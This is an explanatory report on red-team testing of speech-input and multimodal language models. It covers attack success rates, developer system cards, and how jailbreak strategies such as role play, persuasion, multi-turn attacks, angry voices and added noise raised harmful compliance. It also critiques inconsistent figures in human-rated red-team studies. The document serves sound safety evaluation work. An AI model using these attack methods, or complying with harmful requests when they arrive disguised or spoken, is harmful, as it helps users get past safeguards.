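# Adversarial robustness testing of speech-input multimodal language models

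## How speech-input models work and what a red-team study measures

A speech-input model, also called an audio language model or speech LLM, is a language model that accepts recorded or live speech as part of the user's request. ChatGPT's voice mode runs on one, Google's Gemini models take audio as well as text, and anyone can download and inspect smaller ones such as Qwen2-Audio. Developers usually give language models safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output, to find and measure its weaknesses. For speech-input models, the main worry is that safeguards that work on typed requests may fail when the same requests are spoken.

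The main result in these studies is nearly always the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a study counts the model as having complied. If a tester sends 200 harmful requests and counts 30 harmful answers, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on much more than the model's safety training, including how the system processes the sound.

### Two designs

The older design is a pipeline, or cascade. A speech recognition program turns the recording into text, an ordinary language model answers the text, and a text-to-speech program reads the answer aloud if the product replies in speech. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, call this a strong baseline for many tasks, but errors in one stage compound in the next, and the text model never receives the speaker's tone, which often reveals sarcasm. The pipeline is attractive for safety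 work because it produces a transcript. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, suggests this design for running policy checks on the text before the language model responds.

The other design feeds audio into the model directly. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides this design into an acoustic encoder, a projector (often called an adapter) and a language model "backbone". The encoder turns the sound wave X into a sequence of representations, H = Enc(X). The adapter reshapes H, and usually shortens it, so that it resembles the vectors the backbone uses for text. The backbone then generates an answer from the adapted audio and any typed text.

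The speech representation H comes in two forms. Continuous features are vectors of real numbers, one for each short slice of sound. Discrete tokens are entries from a fixed codebook, which turn speech into a string of symbols, like text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?*, built both from the same encoders. For the tokens, they sorted the encoder's vectors into 2,000 clusters, replaced each vector with its cluster's number, merged consecutive repeats and combined frequent sequences into single tokens. For the continuous features, they kept the vectors, concatenated neighbouring ones to halve the sequence length, and passed the result through one linear layer.

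Wang and colleagues calculate that a second of speech takes 32 × 1,024 × 25 = 819,200 bits as continuous features and 13 × 50 = 650 bits as clustered tokens, though they note that much of the larger number is redundancy. The tokens lose mostly tone. With one encoder (WavLM-Large) and an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the continuous version recognised a speaker's emotion 65.87% of the time and the token version 36.12%, while both got nearly every word right on clean read speech. Luo and colleagues see a safety trade-off, since tokens may discard acoustic cues that matter, while continuous features keep them but give an attacker more to exploit.

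The two designs overlap more in practice than their diagrams suggest. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared direct-audio models with pipelines built on the same backbone, so that differences in reasoning ability would not affect the result. One model, Ultravox, agreed almost perfectly with its matching pipeline when sorting news stories by topic (0.93 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged much more from its own pipeline. Knowing that a model takes audio directly is therefore a poor guide to how it will fail. The comparison used classification tasks and did not test refusals, so it does not show how either model handles a harmful request.

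Some current products combine several models. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, has a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder work to a separate text model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*, the text model can be GPT-6 Astra or one from another company. A tester who gets a harmful answer from such a system may not know which part of it failed.

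### One request, from microphone to score

The tester starts with a sentence, usually from a written list. A popular list is AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests averaging about 12 words each. A sentence written to be typed may sound odd aloud, and a tester who rewords it to sound natural has already changed the request.

The test request must then be spoken. Most studies use synthetic speech, which a text-to-speech system generates from text, because it is cheap and every model can be given the same file. OpenAI's developer guide recommends it for controlled first tests, followed by human recordings to test the effects of real voices, microphones and pauses. Spoken requests differ in accent and mood as well as in words. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the words and the synthetic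 speaker fixed and varied only the emotion. One open model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, gave unsafe answers to 3.27% of requests in a neutral voice and 8.01% in an angry one. The rate barely changed for some other models, and no single emotion was the worst for every model.

When Billa added background babble as loud as the speaker, a strong pipeline lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy on tasks that need only the words, while the direct-audio models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of those tasks. In a live call, the connection can also alter the sound. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that when data arrives late, the software stretches the audio slightly and then speeds it up to catch up. They also describe the "turn detector" in older voice systems, a tiny model that guesses when the user has finished speaking. If it guesses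 too early, it cuts the user off, and the language model has to answer an incomplete request.

After that the system has to recover the words. The standard measure of how well speech recognition does this is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words dropped + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone asks, "Please tell me which of these mushrooms are not poisonous", and the transcript reads, "Please tell me which of those mushrooms are poisonous", two of the ten words are wrong or missing, so the word error rate is 20%. Each error contributes 10 percentage points, but only the loss of "not" reverses the question. In Billa's tests on classifying text as positive or negative, 66% of the errors that Ultravox shared with its pipeline involved a flawed transcript, and one lost negation can be enough to flip the answer. Yet a pipeline with a much weaker recogniser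 agreed almost perfectly with one that had a strong recogniser, so many recognition errors don't change the answer. A study that reports only an average word error rate therefore doesn't show whether the model understood each request.

A direct-audio model may have no transcript to examine, so some studies add a comprehension check, a separate test of whether the model understood the request. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) therefore reports "comprehension-aware" attack success rates.

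Commercial products also run filters around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on the user's speech and the model's answers during the conversation; the system can interrupt a response, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Uberti and Malkani mention that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate messages, which a server pieces together from partial transcripts and timing. The voice model works from the sound itself, so a filter and the model it guards can receive slightly different versions of the same request.

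Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, so a model can refuse a recorded request once and comply with the same recording the next time. Feng and colleagues turned this randomness off. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, left it on and asked each question five times. Counting a request as successful if any one of several attempts works will give a higher success rate than trying each request once.

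The last component is the judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful. Feng and colleagues scored the same answers in two ways, first by searching for stock refusal phrases and then by having OpenAI's GPT-4o read them. When the open model SALMONN 7B was given requests in a neutral voice, 82.69% of its answers contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o rated only 34.23% as unsafe. Nearly half the answers were neither a recognisable refusal nor harmful, so the model would seem far more dangerous if judged only by the missing refusal phrases than if judged only by GPT-4o's ratings.

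### Why safety training on text might not carry over

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which developers attach a speech front end to a text model that has already had safety training. The text model learned to refuse from typed examples. Whether it also refuses a spoken request depends on where the front end's adapter places that request in the model's internal space. If the spoken version lands close to the typed one, the refusal should carry over without further safety training. Otherwise, the model might interpret the request correctly and still not refuse.

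Yang and colleagues raised this worry in 2024 and looked for evidence of it in the models' internal representations. In Qwen-Audio (the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio), harmful and harmless questions formed distinguishable groups when typed but overlapped when spoken. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a two-dimensional plot of a space with thousands of dimensions. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that models using discrete tokens may inherit more of the backbone's safety, since their audio tokens sit closer to text tokens. Their own attack success rates for plain spoken requests are inconclusive. The rates ranged from 6% to 30% for the three token-based models and from 0% to 66% for the seven that use continuous features, so the form of the audio input can't fully explain the differences between models.

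The further training that teaches a text model to handle audio can also weaken its refusals, even for typed requests. When Yang and colleagues typed harmful questions into Qwen-Audio with no audio input, it gave harmful answers in 7.47% of attempts, compared with 2.17% for its underlying text model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) examines the case where the added training data is harmless.

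Some recent evidence suggests that safety behaviour learned from text does transfer to speech. *Causal Localization* studied a "direction" inside the model, a pattern of activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, and removed it to see whether the model leaned less towards refusing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction found using the text backbone alone also worked in the full audio model, which suggests that spoken requests reach the refusal behaviour the backbone learned from text. The paper measured only the first token of the answer and limits its claim to that. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for speech, also found that refusal of harmful requests carries over from text with little loss. The idea that text safety fails to transfer is therefore a hypothesis, and quite possibly true of only some models.

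The natural way to test how a request's form affects a model is to use a matched pair, in which the same request appears in two forms, such as typed and spoken, and nothing else differs. This is difficult because many speech-input models expect a typed instruction alongside the recording, and that instruction can itself change how the model behaves. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a typed version with a near-identical instruction.

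### Three questions under one number

Studies report attack success rates for different kinds of experiments. Some test whether a model complies with ordinary harmful requests spoken aloud. Others test jailbreaks, which are requests deliberately disguised, for example with a role play or an elaborate argument. A third kind tests whether altering the audio changes the result while the words stay the same. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. In *VoxSafeBench*, every open model and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of undisguised harmful requests, but most models refused fewer than 15% of typed requests when the attack was spread over several turns of conversation.

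JALMBench keeps separate groups of requests that roughly follow this division, and its averages for spoken input across 12 models show how much rides on the choice:

| Kind of spoken request | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, read out | 16.3% |
| Disguised requests from text attacks, read out | 37.5% |
| Attacks designed for audio models | 72.9% |

The most successful attack in the last row, at 97.3%, used another language model to reword the request repeatedly and then had a standard synthetic voice read out the result. Because this attack changed the words and not the voice, it belongs with the disguised requests under the division above, and the row can't be read as the damage done by manipulating sound. The counting rules also differ between attacks. One of the text attacks tries 40 persuasive phrasings of each request and is counted as successful if any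 of them works.

The emotion experiment by Feng and colleagues isolates the effect of altered audio much better, because it kept the words fixed and used the unaltered neutral voice as a baseline. Yang and colleagues paired typed harmful questions with meaningless noise or silence. For Qwen-Audio, this shifted the share of questions that drew a harmful answer by as much as 32.58 percentage points compared with no audio.

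### Testing from the outside

Researchers can inspect the internal states of a model like Qwen2-Audio, but they can usually test a commercial model only by sending inputs and observing outputs, either in its app or through its programming interface, which lets other software send it requests. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered fewer than 2% of their plain harmful questions in any form. They suggested this might be because Google had trained it on several kinds of input from the start, and noted that it also had a separate safety filter, but they had no documentation to verify the first explanation. OpenAI arranged for internal and external red teamers to test GPT-Live's safety training with the system-level protections off. Outside researchers ordinarily can't turn such protections off, so a low attack success rate may reflect a well-trained model or a weak model behind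 a good filter.

The company providing a model can also respond to the tester. In its guide to the Realtime API, its programming interface for live speech, OpenAI recommends that developers attach an identifier to each end user so that it can act against individuals who misuse the service. According to the GPT-Live system card, automated monitors may end a call or degrade the service after repeated abuse involving biological or chemical topics. A red-team study looks much like repeated abuse, so if it sends several hundred harmful requests from one account, the system's behavior may change during the study.

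## What developers report about their own tests of spoken input

Unlike outside testers, a developer can switch off its model's filters, keep the model version fixed and send thousands of harmful requests without losing its account. Outsiders learn about the results mainly from system cards and model cards, which companies publish alongside a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Some of these documents give detailed scores for speech, while others give only general assurances.

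### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is an early and fairly detailed example. GPT-4o processes text, images and sound in a single neural network. More than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, tried it from early March to late June 2024. They worked in four phases, on increasingly finished versions:

| Phase | Red teamers | Version of the model | Form of the test |
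|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | With early safety measures | Single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | With improved safety measures | Longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates for release | Live conversations in the iPhone app |

OpenAI mainly wanted the red teamers to discover problems, and then built measurable tests around some of what they found. The card therefore gives no success rate for the red teamers' own attacks and no breakdown of safety results across the 45 languages.

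To compare speech with text, OpenAI reused its safety tests for typed input. Its text-to-speech system, Voice Engine, converted the requests to speech, GPT-4o answered in speech, and an automatic classifier scored a transcript of the answer. The share of answers that were not unsafe was 0.99 for typed requests and 1.00 for spoken ones. The share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse was 0.89 typed and 0.91 spoken. The largest gap in any harm category was for non-violent crime, where typed requests scored 0.97 and spoken ones 1.00. OpenAI concluded that its refusal training on text carried over to audio.

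The second score matters because a model that refused everything would get a perfect result on the first. GPT-4o evidently didn't do that. But a test on which the typed version already scores 0.99 has little room to show a difference, and the card doesn't include the number of requests. There was also no separate comprehension check, so some spoken requests may have drawn a harmless answer only because the model misheard them. The comparison also changed both the input and the output from text to speech. It supports the claim that GPT-4o handled plain harmful requests about equally well in both modes, but provides little evidence about requests designed to get past its safeguards.

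OpenAI acknowledges several limits of converting text tests to speech. Some text makes no sense aloud, such as code or an algebra problem full of brackets, and a wrong answer may then be caused by the synthetic voice. Synthetic requests may also differ from what users say, because they lack the range of intonation, background noise and overlapping talk in real calls. Scoring only the words of the answer misses anything wrong with its sound, such as an unexpected change of voice.

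These scored tests, which gave reassuring results, used clean synthetic speech. Outside them, OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that poor recordings, background noise and echoes made the model's safety behaviour less robust, and that interrupting the model had a similar effect. The card gives no figures for these conditions.

OpenAI tested whether the speaker's voice affected when the model refused requests. It generated requests in three of its preset voices and in 27 voices based on English samples from speakers in many countries, and found no overall difference. All the requests were in English, which OpenAI notes as a gap for future tests to fill.

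### A count of 38 models

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, examined how common such reporting was as of June 2026. They covered 38 models, four of them proprietary, taking only the newest version from each family. All 38 accept speech, follow instructions and give open-ended answers, which excludes single-task models such as OpenAI's transcription model Whisper. The researchers searched the models' cards and technical reports for eight terms, including "red teaming", "jailbreak" and "toxicity", and counted fairness tests as part of safety.

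Only 11 of the 38 models had a documented safety evaluation that stated the languages tested. All 11 evaluations used spoken input, but eight covered only English. The other three were for SeaLLMs-Audio (English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese), Raon Speech (English and Korean) and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. These three models make up 8% of all 38, which is the paper's headline figure, but 27% of the 11 with a documented evaluation. The larger gap is therefore that most developers published no safety test of any kind.

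Microsoft's evaluation of Phi-4-Multimodal had the widest coverage, with spoken input in English, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German, Japanese and Chinese. Microsoft did not release the data, so outsiders cannot check how well the requests work in each language or use them to test other models. A thorough evaluation also does not mean that a model is safe. When Savoldi and colleagues tested Phi-4-Multimodal on RedVox, their set of requests with recorded human voices, it gave harmful or borderline answers up to 44% of the time, depending on the form of the input.

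The developers of three more models address safety without stating which languages they tested. Judging by the survey's full table, these are Google's Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 and Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic. For the two Google models, the table lists text and images as the tested inputs, but not speech. It's a little odd that some of the best-funded companies in the survey are vaguer on this point than the small teams behind several of the open models.

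The survey covered only the newest version in each model family, so the count includes GPT-realtime-2 for OpenAI but not the GPT-4o card. The search for eight terms can also miss a test that a developer describes in other words or publishes elsewhere.

### Commercial voice models in 2026

OpenAI published its card for GPT-Live in July 2026, after the survey. It contains more tests designed for voice than the GPT-4o card but no comparison with typed requests. OpenAI used two sets of requests. One came from recordings that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, after steps to remove personal information. For the other, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its own safety policies and converted them to synthetic speech. It compared GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users, with the older Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores mean safer answers:

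| Category | User recordings: older model | User recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: older model | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
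| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

OpenAI built the first set around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had given poor answers, and aimed the second at areas where it expected its existing models to do badly. A new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would beat the old one on such a test, so the improvements may be smaller than they look. OpenAI warns that the scores don't reflect how often the models fail in ordinary use.

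It is also unclear whether the first set tested spoken input. OpenAI writes that it transcribed the users' audio, generated the model's response and then evaluated that response. GPT-Live could have received either the original recording or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test included real users' words but not their accents, hesitation or background noise. OpenAI states that it used the synthetic requests as audio inputs, so those columns are the safer evidence about speech.

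The score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on user recordings but rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic speech. OpenAI says the fall was not statistically significant, but doesn't give the number of requests. If each request counted once as a pass or a fail, a drop of that size would normally be significant with more than about 300 requests per model, so the set was probably smaller. A test that small could easily miss a real decline of a few percentage points. OpenAI adds that the user recordings include longer conversations and persistent attempts to steer the model, which the synthetic requests may not reproduce.

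The older model's scores also show how much the choice of requests matters. In the 2024 card, the spoken version of GPT-4o, which powered Advanced Voice Mode at its launch, scored 1.00 in both illicit-behaviour categories. In the 2026 card, Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.74 and 0.63. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model, but the harder requests are probably the main reason for the lower scores.

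GPT-Live's red teamers first tested a version with no safety training, to get a baseline, and then completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. Their tests included voices that sound like a child's and deliberate changes to the audio. They worked "across languages", but OpenAI doesn't name the languages or break down any of the scores by language. OpenAI reports that the later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but gives no success rates. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists a card for a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, so the July figures describe an older model.

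OpenAI also sells a separate line of voice models to developers. When it announced GPT-Realtime-2, it reported capability results, including a score 15.2% higher than its predecessor's on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about sound. A higher score may mean that the model understands more spoken requests, including harmful ones, but it doesn't show which requests the model refuses. Savoldi and colleagues' table has no safety evaluation for GPT-Realtime-2 or xAI's Grok Voice Agent.

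Google's documents are much less specific about safety. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), gives exact scores for a live conversation model on three tests of ability, such as 95.9% on Big Bench Audio. On safety, Google reports automated and human evaluations and red teaming, and lists six kinds of content its policies forbid. The card gives no safety score for spoken input and names no language in which Google tested the model's safety. Yet in its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Google calls the model "inherently multilingual" and announces a voice search service based on it for more than 200 countries and territories.

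For the most severe risks, Google DeepMind relied on its evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reasoned that if that model stayed below Google's danger thresholds, the less capable Flash Live should too. This reasoning is sensible for capabilities but doesn't apply to refusals, because a less capable model can easily be more willing to answer a harmful request, particularly one in a form that its safety training didn't cover.

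In August 2026, Google published *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a card for a group of translation and transcription models. Its description of safety testing is nearly identical and also gives no figures. Google acknowledges that the translation model can misidentify the language when speakers have non-native accents, use similar languages or switch quickly between them. A multilingual safety test would need to cover these situations, because a model that misidentifies the language may also misinterpret the request.

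### What outsiders can and can't check

Some of these results could only have come from the developer. OpenAI tested an early version of GPT-4o, which outsiders couldn't access, on requests to identify a person by voice. That version correctly refused 83% of the time, and the released version 98%. OpenAI also separately tested a classifier that checks whether the model is speaking in an approved voice. The classifier caught every deviation in the test, both in English and in other languages. OpenAI still warned that it might cut off more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English.

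Other researchers can't repeat these tests because OpenAI published neither the full set of requests behind the GPT-4o scores nor the recordings behind the GPT-Live scores. It has a good reason to withhold the recordings, which came from its users. Publishing harmful requests also lets developers train later models to refuse exactly those requests without making the models safer in general. But without the requests, nobody else can check whether they were difficult, whether the synthetic voice pronounced them properly or whether the classifier judged the answers correctly.

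OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced access for developers on 10 September 2026, two months after the system card. Outside researchers can now run their own tests, including running the same recordings through the model many times. They still can't reproduce the red teaming, which OpenAI ran partly on versions it never released.

Developers also decide which results to publish, and a company has an obvious interest in leaving out bad ones. But a missing result is only weak evidence that anything went wrong or that no test took place. For example, Google says in its two cards that it did red teaming on both sets of audio models, but it gives no results. Savoldi and colleagues could count only documented evaluations, so developers may have privately tested some of the models without one.

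## Human red-team studies of commercial multimodal models

Outside researchers can still control the requests they send, the choice of raters and what the raters know. Appen, a company that supplies human raters and labelled data to AI developers, controlled all three in a two-phase study of eight commercial models. The study used typed text and still images but no speech, though most of its design would also work for spoken requests. Its published figures also show how much can go wrong between collecting ratings and reporting a rate.

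*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used the same prompts to test a successor from each company: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni.

### Prompts in matched pairs

Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote 363 scenarios in U.S. English: 167 about illegal activity, 128 about unethical behaviour and 68 about disinformation. They wrote each scenario twice, once as text alone and once as text with an image, for a total of 726 prompts. In 211 of the image versions, harmful text accompanied a harmless picture. Another 89 had the text inside the picture, and 63 combined a harmful picture with an innocent or ambiguous caption.

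Nearly all the prompts were jailbreaks. The red teamers chose from six strategies, such as role play, persuasion or telling the model that it isn't allowed to refuse, and used the same strategy in both versions of a scenario. There was no baseline of undisguised requests, so the rates aren't comparable with the near-perfect scores in OpenAI's GPT-4o system card. All the text was original, so the first four models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

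The pairing held the topic and strategy constant, but not always the wording. If the picture showed a person or a product, the typed version had to name or describe it, which gave the model information it otherwise had to extract from the picture. Speech allows a closer match, because a person can read a typed request aloud without changing a word.

### Blind ratings and the mixed model

Each prompt went to all four models through their APIs, with the context reset between prompts. Appen kept one response from each model to each prompt, for a total of 2,904 responses in each phase. Seventeen people rated the first phase's responses and twelve rated the second's, on a scale from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). They gave 82,256 ratings in total, about 16 per response in the first phase and exactly 12 in the second.

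The raters weren't told which model had written a response, which kept the model's reputation from influencing its score. Nobody rated responses to their own prompts. The raters also weren't told whether a prompt had included an image, but this blinding can't have been complete, since a response that describes a picture reveals that there was one.

Agreement between raters varied by model. Van Doren and Ford measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.80 overall but only 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. More than half of the disagreements about Claude were over whether a harmless response was a complete refusal, rather than how harmful the response was.

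To analyse the ratings, both papers used mixed models, which estimate the effects of interest while allowing for the fact that some prompts are more effective and some raters stricter. In simplified form:

log-odds of a harmful rating = model + form + (model × form) + prompt effect + rater effect

The log-odds is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability of a harmful rating. The prompt effect is one number per scenario, and the rater effect is one number per rater. Both are random effects, meaning that the analysis treats the 363 scenarios and the raters as samples from larger populations. In the first phase, the standard deviation was 1.92 for prompt effects and 0.66 for rater effects. A scenario one standard deviation more effective than average multiplied the odds of a harmful rating by about 6.8, while a rater one standard deviation stricter than average roughly doubled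 them.

The formula has no term for the individual response, so when 17 people rate one answer, the analysis treats their ratings largely as separate evidence about the model. The reported margins of error are therefore probably too narrow. Adding raters also can't show whether the model would have refused the same prompt on a second attempt.

### Typed prompts against prompts with images

Van Doren and Ford expected images to make the attacks more successful. Overall, the typed prompts did slightly better, with an attack success rate of 35% compared with 31%. The rates by model, taken from the appendices of the two papers, are much less uniform:

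| Company | First-phase model | With image | Typed | Second-phase model | With image | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

Without GPT-4o, typed prompts in the first phase would have done about one percentage point worse than prompts with images. The overall advantage of typed prompts therefore came mostly from GPT-4o, and it had disappeared in GPT-5. If a speech study reported only an average over several models, a difference specific to one model could easily look general.

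Refusals explain much of the pattern. The raters flagged "default refusals", generic replies that decline to engage, separately from other harmless answers. For GPT-4o, the mixed model in *Alignment Drift* gives an 83% probability of a default refusal when the prompt included an image and 40% when it didn't. For Qwen VL Plus, the probability is 9% with an image and 23% without. For both models, the prompt format that led to more default refusals also led to less harmful responses. GPT-4o may have been more likely to refuse any prompt with an image, whether or not it detected the harm in that prompt.

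Strategy also made a large difference. In the first phase, role play had a fitted success probability of 29%, compared with 5% for telling the model to ignore its instructions. Disinformation prompts succeeded more often than prompts about illegal or unethical acts.

### Conflicting rates for the same responses

For two of the first-phase models, the main text of *Alignment Drift* gives much lower rates than Van Doren and Ford reported for the same responses. It gives under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, compared with about 11% in the earlier report. For GPT-4o, it gives 6.7% for prompts with images and 4.3% for typed ones, compared with 19% earlier. However, an appendix to *Alignment Drift* lists 19% for GPT-4o and 9% for Claude.

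The papers' definitions of attack success rate don't resolve the conflict. Van Doren and Ford define it as the proportion of prompts that drew at least one harmful response from any model, so they must have calculated each model's separate rate another way. *Alignment Drift* divides successful attacks by total attacks, but doesn't define a successful attack.

In the first phase, 19.2% of the ratings for GPT-4o and 10.7% of those for Claude were 2 ("mildly harmful") or higher, which matches Van Doren and Ford's figures. Counting ratings of 2 or higher also reproduces the appendix rates in *Alignment Drift* for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.5. The rate is therefore a share of ratings, not of responses. If 4 of 17 raters call an answer mildly harmful and the others call it harmless, it counts as 4 successes and 13 failures. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues,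 2026), a third Appen paper that uses the same prompts, explicitly defines any rating above 1 as a success.

Van Doren and Ford's appendix also lists a fitted probability of success for each model: 6.7% for GPT-4o, 2.8% for Claude and 71.5% for Pixtral 12B. The main text of *Alignment Drift* gives 6.7%, "below 0.03" and 72% as attack success rates, so the low figures probably came from the mixed model.

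A fitted probability describes an average prompt and an average rater, and it can be far below the share of harmful ratings. GPT-4o's fitted probability of 6.7% rises to 33% for a prompt one standard deviation more effective than average and falls to 1% for a prompt one standard deviation less effective. These two average 17%, because the rise is much larger than the fall. Applying the full spread of prompts and raters to GPT-4o's fitted values gives about 8% for prompts with an image and 29% for typed prompts, close to the 8% and 30% in the raw data. Van Doren and Ford's two sets of numbers are therefore consistent, and the mistake was probably to present one as the other.

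The 4.3% rate for typed prompts to GPT-4o and a 36% rate for Qwen VL Plus with images still can't be reconciled with either paper's tables. *Alignment Drift* also claims that typed prompts were more effective against every first-phase model, but its main text gives higher rates with images for the three first-phase models whose typed and image rates it lists separately. The raw rates support the claim for three of the four models and contradict it for Qwen VL Plus.

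Under a consistent definition, the attack success rate rises from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, though this difference may not reflect a real increase. Comparing the 4% to 7% for GPT-4o with the 27% for GPT-5 would overstate the change because those figures use different definitions of success.

### Whether the newer models were less safe

*Alignment Drift* takes its title from the differences between the two phases. The attack success rate rose by 8 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 10 for Anthropic's, and fell by 7 for Mistral's and 5 for Alibaba's. The paper concludes that safety doesn't improve steadily from one release to the next. That is plausible, but the results depend heavily on where one draws the line for harm. The percentages below follow from the paper's counts of ratings:

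| Model | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 3 or higher | Default refusals | Rated 2 or higher, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.2% | 62.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 12.7% | 0.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.7% | 5.7% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.1% | 8.2% | 1.4% | 19.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62.4% | 53.4% | 2.1% | 63.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 54.9% | 43.4% | 0.8% | 55.4% |
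| Qwen VL Plus | 38.6% | 30.9% | 31.1% | 56.1% |
| Qwen Omni | 33.9% | 26.9% | 40.0% | 56.5% |

GPT-5 received a slightly smaller share of ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse than GPT-4o. It received more harmful ratings overall, but nearly all the extra ones were mild, and the share rated "extremely harmful" fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Claude's share of harmful ratings rose whether or not mild ratings are counted, but by much less when they are excluded.

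A more basic problem is that the raters changed along with the models. None of the 17 people in the first phase were among the 12 in the second, so the mixed model can't fully separate a decline in safety from a stricter second panel. This shows in the standard errors of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which are about 0.06 for the other first-phase models and about 0.24 for the second-phase models.

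*Same Model, Different Weakness* suggests how much the choice of raters might affect the results. It keeps nine of the twelve English-speaking raters, to match the age and sex of nine Spanish speakers. With nine raters, the English attack success rate is 18.1% for GPT-5 and 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 26.6% and 19.1% with all twelve. The lower rates are close to those of the models' predecessors, so the apparent decline in safety almost disappears.

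The two papers seem to use the same English ratings, since the models, prompts and number of raters all match. If so, the three omitted raters must have scored about 52% of GPT-5's responses as harmful to some degree, compared with 18% for the other nine. They must also have found GPT-5 more harmful than Qwen Omni (about 42%), whereas the other nine found Qwen Omni more harmful. The researchers have released the annotation data, so others can check this.

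*Same Model, Different Weakness* reports that attack success rates fell in three of the four model families, including OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate barely changed in English, but the paper reports a drop because it compares a rate of 19.2% for English responses alone with an average of 14.7% across English and Spanish responses.

An easy remedy would have been to save the old responses and have the second panel rate a random sample of them, mixed in with the new ones. The same people would then have judged at least some responses from both generations. The comparison would still not isolate the effect of an update, because some successors are quite different products. Pixtral Large, for example, is both newer and bigger than Pixtral 12B.

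Developers' documents give little help in tracking such changes. In *The Moving Target*, an audit of twelve versions of open chat models, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) note that model cards list safety scores without measurement dates, and that developers routinely carry the same score over to later versions.

### Refusals as a separate result

Both Appen papers attribute Claude's low harm ratings partly to frequent refusals. *Alignment Drift* states that Claude had the highest default refusal rates in both phases, but its own table shows that GPT-4o had the highest rate in the first phase (62.8%) and Qwen Omni in the second (40.0%). Raters labeled only 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings as default refusals, yet it had the lowest attack success rate of the four newer models. Most of Claude's harmless answers evidently either engaged with the prompt in some way or declined in words that raters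 didn't consider generic.

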